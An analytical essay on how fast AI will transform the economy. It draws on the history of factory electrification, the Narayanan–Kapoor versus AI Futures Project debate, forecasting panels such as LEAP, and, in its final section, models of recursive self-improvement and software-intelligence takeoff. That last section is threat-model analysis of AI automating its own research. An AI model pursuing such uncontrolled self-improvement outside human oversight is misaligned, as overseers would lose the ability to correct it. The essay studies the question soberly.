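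A nineteenth-century factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how it turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

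Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years, most owners who bought one simply replaced the steam engine with it and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed. Engineers then developed group drive, which divided machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The large gains came later with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories. They could also arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, and close one department without stopping the others.

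Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, according to David. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The table, calculated from the indexes that Devine reproduces, shows how productivity in American manufacturing changed over each decade.

| Decade | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
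|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | +15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | +72% | +52% |

Factories' output per dollar of equipment fell for thirty years. Group drive may have contributed, because factories that adopted it often bought motors while keeping the old shafts and belts. The gains from electrification came about forty years after the first power stations.

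Engineers understood the potential of electric factories by 1900, but owners had sensible reasons to wait. A steam-powered factory that still worked was not worth tearing down. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional utilities replaced small local ones, which required political changes to free the utilities from regulation by individual towns. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new factory designs one site at a time.

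David found that the growth of motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the speed-up in productivity growth in the 1920s. Other changes also contributed. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. High schools were also producing workers who could learn new routines quickly.

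### What the comparison can and cannot show

Electrification shows that a clearly superior technology can take forty years to deliver its gains, because they come from rebuilding everything around it. It doesn't show that AI will take as long. David and Wright warned against using the analogy that way. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge was bound to come or how fast computers would spread, which depended on decisions nobody had yet made.

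Using the analogy to predict a date requires choosing a starting year, and the history of the dynamo doesn't show which year is right. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is 2062, while forty years from the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012 is 2052. David started counting for the computer around 1970, with the first microprocessors, so if AI is a late improvement to the computer, the forty years ended around 2010.

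Britain's experience suggests that latecomers can move faster. Britain created a national authority for electricity supply only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright's explanation is that a follower can copy a mature design without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If a few companies work out how to organise themselves around AI, others might copy them within years. But British productivity grew much more slowly than American productivity had in the 1920s, so copying the technology did not bring the full benefit.

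The reasons Sarma and colleagues gave for expecting AI to spread faster than electricity have limits. Companies can adopt software without waiting for a building to wear out, but David, writing about computers, saw a problem with this. A decaying factory eventually forces its owner to rebuild, whereas a company can keep its old procedures and records indefinitely. AI that helps organise its own adoption would help most where the obstacle is a lack of know-how. It would help less with something like American air traffic control, which, Narayanan and Kapoor note, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

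### Have adoption lags shortened?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags have shortened, from more than a century for steamships to around 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones.

The 45-year figure is the average delay before a technology reaches a country, across rich and poor countries alike. It doesn't measure how long people then take to make full use of the technology, so it doesn't confirm David's forty years. For AI this delay has nearly vanished, because a company can release a model in most of the world on the same day. But a technology that arrives sooner won't necessarily transform a society sooner. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had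 been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw much the same distinction when they insist that deployment is not diffusion. In their view the people who rushed to ChatGPT in its first two months were mostly curious early adopters, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They give two examples of how shallow use can be:

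- Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.
- In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe their dictation. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

The ChatGPT example is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A change in product design removed a barrier that had lasted a year, without retraining or new laws. They also thought ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after the early rush, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The medical example is stronger, because malpractice law and professional codes give doctors reasons for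 caution that a redesigned chatbot would not remove.

### The reply: AI as abnormal technology

Scott Alexander and his colleagues answered the essay in the summer of 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious ones. A hospital that buys a sepsis detector needs meetings, contracts, installation and training, while a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type a question. Alexander, a doctor, reported that he and a growing number of his medical colleagues regularly ask language models to check their treatment plans. The paper also cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and another in which the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argued that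 people can adopt AI without permission because it fits into their work much as a human assistant would.

Some of this evidence is poor. The reply states that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models. More importantly, another reader objected that many risks depend on how soon AI controls real processes, which can lag far behind personal use. This reader still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved had started using email.

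Narayanan and Kapoor's guide makes a similar distinction. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can catch errors even if the chatbot is unreliable, but the doctor still makes the decision and is still liable for it. The patient may get better care while the hospital employs the same people in the same roles, much as factories that installed electric motors at first kept their old drive shafts.

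This answer works for most of the economy, but less well against the AI Futures Project's other point, that only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI quickly for its scenario to happen. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers were already delegating experiments to AI. If automated research leads to vastly more capable AI, slow adoption by hospitals won't prevent that. Slow adoption could still delay the economic effects, and the AI Futures Project accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories.

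The two sides also disagree about what made self-driving cars slow. The AI Futures Project blames data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so there is no law of nature that says it must take decades, and future AI may learn as efficiently as they do. But learning to drive is not the same as proving that a car is safe. American roads see roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a new system does no worse, a company that relied on road testing alone would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get that far by luck only 5% of the time:

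*e*^(−300 million / 100 million) = *e*^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

Faster learning doesn't shorten that test, though simulation or evidence from less serious accidents might. The calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor where failures are rare and deadly, but most office work doesn't require that kind of proof.

### "Unless and until"

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their thesis by saying that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability in the laboratory from its deployment. People can intervene all along that chain, which is one reason the pair favour policies that make society resilient. They said this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and better technical design can't remove them.

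They called this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. It is too weak to give a date, since someone could agree that AI changes society only through products, adoption and reorganisation, and still expect all of that to take five years. Their forecast of decades rests instead on a judgement about how long each stage lasts, which the historical and institutional evidence above supports.

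They also refused to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, as Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors had asked them to. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and they think detailed scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. This is honest about uncertainty, but it makes their forecast harder to check than Kokotajlo's. They did firmly predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did either, they would need to revise their view of what it can do, though their account of slow adoption could still be right.

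By the summer of 2026, Narayanan had attached an explicit condition to the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defends it as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, after which AI's effects could look very different from those of the past. A footnote to the 2025 guide had already acknowledged that he and Kapoor were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved, but the main text said the AI community was nowhere close. In Seoul he told AI researchers that their own field was the first to face the need to adapt, and that they should take self-improvement seriously.

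This is a large concession, because it makes the forecast of decades conditional, just as the AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. A reader who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor have written about past technologies and still doubt that it will apply in 2028.

But Narayanan did not say that a discontinuity was near, and he said he was not worried about it. He also denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right about that, self-improving AI could arrive soon and most people could still have jobs for years afterwards.

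His condition is also hard to apply because the fast scenarios contain no single moment of discontinuity. As the AI Futures Project pointed out in its reply, change can be continuous and still be very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that the automation of AI research would increase gradually. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled fits both that prediction and the early part of an intelligence explosion.

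### Fast capabilities, slow daily life

Some people who work closely with AI expect rapid technical progress but slow change for most of the public. Nathan Lambert, who builds AI models and writes about AI research, took a few weeks off for his wedding in 2026 and noticed how little AI mattered to the people around him. He had used it only for searching and designing the seating chart. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI a "rounding error" in everyday life and says we are in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion. AI has given ordinary households little they can touch, whereas earlier industrial revolutions gave them cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and bicycles. He thinks an American's home, appliances and relationships will probably look much the same in 50 years.

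Lambert only partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, though. He thinks AI is already as fundamental to knowledge work as electricity, or will be within about 18 months, and he estimates that knowledge work makes up roughly half of the American economy. He also expects technology companies to produce far more with fewer staff. A change of that size in half the economy would count as a societal transformation even if people's homes looked the same. He compares the risk to Engels' pause, the period from about 1790 to 1840 when the British economy grew rapidly but working-class wages stagnated. On his account, transformation could come quickly for some people and take half a century to benefit the rest.

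Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, sees nothing unusual in how people are adopting generative AI. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), which reproduces his talk to a historians' conference, draws on decades of sociological research. In his account, hype encourages people to experiment, a few early adopters show what a tool is good for, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious and somebody can explain it easily. People stop using tools that disappoint them. Vinsel does think AI is useful, and he told the historians that its value for their research was already beyond question.

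His model fits people who choose their own tools, such as a historian who can put off learning to use a chatbot for years. He acknowledges that managers sometimes make that choice for their workers. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a company can hand its customer service to AI without waiting for its staff to find the software useful.

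## What panels of experts and forecasters expect

Most specialists who make numerical forecasts about AI take a position between those of the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor. They typically expect AI to matter about as much as electricity by 2040, but expect US growth, employment and inequality to stay mostly within historical ranges. The best evidence for this middle view comes from two survey projects by the Forecasting Research Institute. The projects share several researchers and much of their question design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

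### How the panel works

Surveys of AI researchers go back more than a decade. The largest well-known one, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 people and produced the medians of 2047 and 2116 discussed earlier. Most of these surveys sampled researchers who had published at AI conferences, and any payment they offered was for taking part, not for accuracy. The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. In a 2014 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found that AI theorists were more likely to respond and more worried about AI's effects.

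The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to fix these problems by surveying the same people every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its 339 experts are highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers at think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same questions. The second monthly survey, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

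In a typical question, panellists forecast the share of American work hours that people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030. They see background information, past figures and the exact rule for settling the answer. They then give a median, and often a 25th and 75th percentile, and explain their reasoning. The median expert forecast 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024, with a 25th percentile of 9%.

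LEAP ties part of its payments to accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. Under the best-known rule, the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²,

which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. The incentive is weaker for questions about 2040, since nobody can settle them for years.

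The researchers also survey members of the public for comparison, weighting the sample to match the American population. These respondents spend a median of 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. They expect slower progress on most questions. For example, their median forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 10%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap, because members of the public with good forecasting records in other studies predicted neither faster nor slower progress than those with bad records. In spring 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

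### Forecasts for 2040 and beyond

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked where AI would stand on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (a new epoch for the planet), for a total of 70% for level 8 or above. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

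Panellists had answered the same question in summer 2025. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 multiplies the expected impact by about 1.6, and a rise of 0.39 by about 2.5. Some individual forecasts moved much more than these averages. Across the panel, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

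The experts' median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most panellists coming to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same condition, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
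|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies two medians, and the result can differ from the median of the experts' overall chances. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, a 50%, 90% and 20% chance that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 72% and 19%, with a median of 30%.

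Experts give a 35% chance that AI will rival or surpass agriculture in importance by 2040, but only about a 20% chance that AGI will exist by 2039. Some may think AI could be that important without meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI, and others may have answered two hard questions inconsistently. Either way, the panel's late AGI date doesn't mean its members expect little to happen before then.

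### A misreported question

LEAP's first wave also described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used.

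The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists, looking back from the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues at first reported as the chance the average expert gave that scenario. News sites such as Aigazine repeated the figure.

The difference matters. Take a forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

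0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%,

while the single most likely share is 10%. Neither is her probability of rapid progress. With the same assumptions about the panel, an average answer of 23% would correspond to a probability of only about 16%.

titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, published an explanation of the error. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute then revised both the paper and its announcement. The corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. No correction can recover the experts' actual probabilities, because some of them probably misread the question in the same way as the people who wrote it up. The error affects one question of 18 in the first report, though it was the one that came closest to asking how fast AI would progress overall.

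### Growth, jobs and wealth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios to separate how capable AI becomes from what capable AI does to the economy. Economic forecasts usually mix the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and forecast economic outcomes twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming a particular scenario had come true.

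On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. No group gave the rapid scenario more than 18%. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 were as follows.

| Measure (United States) | Recent value | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
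| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

A growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than those of official and private forecasters, who typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast is about 4% for economists and AI specialists combined, and 5.3% for the AI specialists alone. At the economists' rates, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in their all-things-considered forecast.

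The fall in labour-force participation is more striking, but some of it would happen anyway as the population ages. Economists expect a rate of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow. The remaining 4.2 points equal roughly 11 million of the about 270 million people aged 16 and over, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. Economists expect an unemployment rate of only 6% in the same scenario. Both forecasts can be right because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could therefore miss most of the change.

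Karger and colleagues point to historical parallels for the growth, participation and wealth figures. American output grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, workforce participation was below 60% before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and the richest tenth held about 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% growth that some technologists discuss.

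That is a strange result. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and robots can assist in any home or factory, yet this would add only about one percentage point to growth two decades later. The economists explained this mainly by slow and uneven adoption, often citing electrification as a precedent. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, ageing and social unrest. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies must go from city to city and deal with one regulation after another. Slow adoption explains a delay well, but it is a less convincing explanation for low growth in 2050, when such AI would have existed for 20 years.

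A minority also gave forecasts much higher than the medians. Karger and colleagues gave LEAP's panel a shorter version of their survey in February 2026. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the panel's AI industry and policy specialists gave a central forecast of at least 11% growth for 2050, which would double the economy in under seven years. For the same scenario, the original economists' combined forecast put the chance of labor force participation falling below 45% at about one in seven, a level without precedent in modern American data.

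Respondents' economic forecasts don't explain their policy preferences very well. Economists and the public gave similar forecasts, but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them supported. They thought a job guarantee would do more than any other listed policy to keep people in the labour force, so they must oppose it for other reasons, such as its cost or their view of what governments do well.

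Respondents didn't expect faster progress to make people much happier, either. Economists' forecasts of average life satisfaction barely changed between scenarios. LEAP's tenth wave, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, found a similar pattern. Its forecasters associated rapid progress with more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and with a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

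### What the economists disagree about

Two economists' growth forecasts might differ because they disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what effect capable AI will have on growth. A 2025 analysis by Cunningham concluded that economists disagree about AI's capabilities, not its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts into four parts and reached the opposite conclusion.

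They treated each economist's forecast as a probability distribution and combined the distributions into one. Drawing a number from the combined distribution is like picking a scenario, then an economist, then a number from that economist's distribution for that scenario. The numbers vary for four reasons, whose shares of the variation add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
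|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation is uncertainty that economists would face even if they all agreed. For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1% of the variation, and disagreement about its arrival accounts for 0.3%. Economists did disagree about how likely the scenarios were, with a quarter of them giving the slow one 17% or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more, but this made little difference to their growth forecasts.

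However, the result follows largely from the economists' belief that AI capability has a small effect on growth. The share of variance from disagreement about scenarios depends on the square of the gap in growth between them. The published figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point in 2030. If it were ten points and nothing else changed, the variance from disagreement about scenarios would be about a hundred times larger, and about twice the variance from disagreement about effects. In an invented example that Karger and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the gap is about five points, and disagreement about scenarios has a share of 11%, compared with 3% for disagreement about effects. So the decomposition describes how these economists think, but it doesn't establish why they disagree with Kokotajlo, who expects capable AI to change everything.

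The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about AI's effects. And the scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045 would seem to disagree about economics. This may partly explain why the figure for participation in 2050 is so high. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different abilities under the same label, but they think this had a limited effect because the written explanations showed broadly similar readings.

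### The record so far

LEAP has existed for less than 18 months, so few of its questions have answers yet. Two prominent questions about AI capability have answers, or nearly have them, and progress on both was faster than the panel expected.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems since the list appeared in 2000. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, and Aigazine reports a figure of 20% by 2030. The forecast event happened within a year. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. The dispute over credit, which concerns unpublished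 work by outside mathematicians, hardly affects the forecast because the question also counted substantial help.

The panel correctly thought a solution by 2040 was more likely than not, giving it a 60% chance, and a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%. But the solution came sooner than the panel expected. If its 20% chance by the end of 2030 is spread evenly over the period, the first year gets about 4%, which matches the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. The panel seems to have based its short-range forecast on the past pace of human mathematicians and added almost nothing for AI. The superforecaster interviewed by the institute had not found this question harder than others, though he added that only the results would show whether it was.

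When a panel answers dozens of questions, some events it gave a 4% chance will happen even if its probabilities are excellent. But the second test went the same way. In Wave 8, the institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that experts expected by the end of the year had happened within 18 days of the survey's opening.

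The experts' forecast amounts to a doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run trend in METR's original paper but is much slower than the recent pace. They expected even slower progress after that, with the 80% horizon not reaching eight hours until 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take well over two years. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November for its 50% horizon, it passed eight hours in autumn 2026.

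The scenarios have also become outdated quickly. Economists gave 39% to the "slow" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, but the 27-hour horizons that METR reported in November suggest that its software part has more or less arrived. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, though, and METR's result doesn't cover the scenario's household robots.

In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists about future AI results. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. This comparison favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, because it leaves out predicted breakthroughs that never came. Still, it agrees with Todd's finding that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more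 than most. They seem to have noticed this, since in Wave 8 they raised their forecasts more than the experts did and gave earlier median dates for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

### Who answers, and what they have in front of them

One possible reason for the slow forecasts is that the experts who answered were unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed a survey that took about eight hours. The economists among them were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location changed little, but it can't correct for the unknown opinions of people who didn't respond. An engineer who expects AGI next year may decline the survey, even for $100 an hour, and so may a professor who thinks the whole subject is hype, so the direction of the bias is unclear. LEAP does reach some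 people at the frontier, since 20 of the 76 industry experts in its first three waves worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Anchoring is a likelier cause. Karger and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have stuck too closely to the historical data displayed prominently in the survey. LEAP also shows past figures, and on one question the figure was too low. Panellists forecasting AI-assisted work hours saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study whose later version implied about 4%. Their forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times 2% but only about four times 4%. If they made their forecast by multiplying the starting value, the outdated figure may have halved their answer. The economists in the other survey forecast 10% for the same quantity, so forecasts of this kind are not very stable.

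Anchoring on the past does more harm on some questions than others. American growth has stayed within a fairly narrow range through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, and forecasters would need a very good reason to ignore that. One solved problem in 25 years is much less evidence, and it comes from a period when AI could not do research mathematics at all.

LEAP's designers hope to use accuracy on short-range questions to identify whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. This is reasonable for forecasts of AI capability. Anyone who gave the Millennium question more than 81% now has some claim to more trust on AGI dates than someone who gave it less than 30%, since the first forecaster considered the event at least 2.7 times as likely. Such a record is much weaker evidence of who can forecast labour-force participation in 2050, which also depends on employers, pensions and politics.

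The panellists' answers show how weak the link is between forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of economic growth. When LEAP's panel took the economic survey in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in Karger and colleagues' sample, but the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both. Forecasters who believe that even the rapid scenario adds only one percentage point to growth can accept that they were badly wrong about AI and leave their economic forecasts almost unchanged. The short-range questions that would test those economic forecasts are about AI use, such as AI-assisted work hours and robotaxi rides, and most of them don't resolve until 2027 or later.

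## Whether AI that does AI research would make progress jump

If AI takes over AI research, it would produce better AI, which could then do more research. Electric motors raised factory output, but people still had to design the next motor. Comparisons with electricity would therefore be much less useful for forecasting AI progress, because they show how long people take to adopt a technology that improves at a human pace. Narayanan leaves this possibility out of his forecast that change will take decades, while the AI Futures Project bases its dates on it.

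### The feedback condition

Once AI does the research, two effects work against each other. Better software raises software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, so the company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Forecasters summarise the balance as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

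Suppose AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and the company has twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

At *r* = 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. The two months for the first doubling in the table is an assumption made only for illustration.

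| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten (a thousandfold gain) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 9.5 months | 49 months |
| 1 | The same | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 17 days | 12 months |

Progress can jump even if *r* is below 1. If software efficiency triples every year before automation, it doubles about every 7.6 months. In the first row, each of the first eight doublings would be faster than that, and together they would take 32 months instead of 61. Progress would jump when AI took over the research and then gradually lose its extra speed. It would keep accelerating without more chips only if *r* were above 1.

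Taken literally, *r* = 1.25 implies infinitely many doublings in about 15 months, the same absurdity titotal found in the *AI 2027* timelines model. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call such growth hyperbolic. They expect frictions to slow it into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite, but say nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin.

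### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has measured *r* for research that AI does alone, so the estimates come from human research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times effort does. Genewein and colleagues cite measurements in which algorithms became 3 to 6 times as efficient each year. At the lower figure, efficiency doubled 1.58 times a year, so *r* is about 1.6 if research effort doubled each year, 1 if it tripled, and 0.8 if it quadrupled. Uncertainty about how fast research effort grew could therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

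Published estimates of *r* also fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research on several kinds of software. Their central value was below 1 for the chess engine Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress soon slows sharply. At 3.6, each takes 0.6 times as long. If *r* is distributed evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

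### Scarce computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more AI researchers don't bring more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises the rate of progress by only 46%. Returns to the combined research effort would then have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the feedback to accelerate. At returns of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. Estimating *r* from past data can easily leave out this effect, because computing power grew throughout the period those data cover.

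But better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Genewein and colleagues compare a gain in algorithmic efficiency to owning more hardware. If the computing power needed for an experiment falls as fast as that needed for AI labour, doubling efficiency lets the same chips support twice as many researchers and twice as many tests, and the threshold returns to 1. The real threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8. Small experiments will need less computing power, but researchers can confirm some ideas only in training runs close to the size of the largest models, and companies tend to make those runs bigger whenever they can.

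### Retraining, and the length of a takeoff

Many discoveries help AI researchers only after a company uses those discoveries to train a new model. In the example with *r* = 1.25, all the doublings after the tenth would together take under four months. A company whose training runs last three months could complete only one more run in that time, so its AI researchers could not improve continuously. But a company can combine many discoveries in one run, and some changes need no new model, such as more efficient ways to run an existing one, so retraining limits how often the AI researchers improve more than how much they improve.

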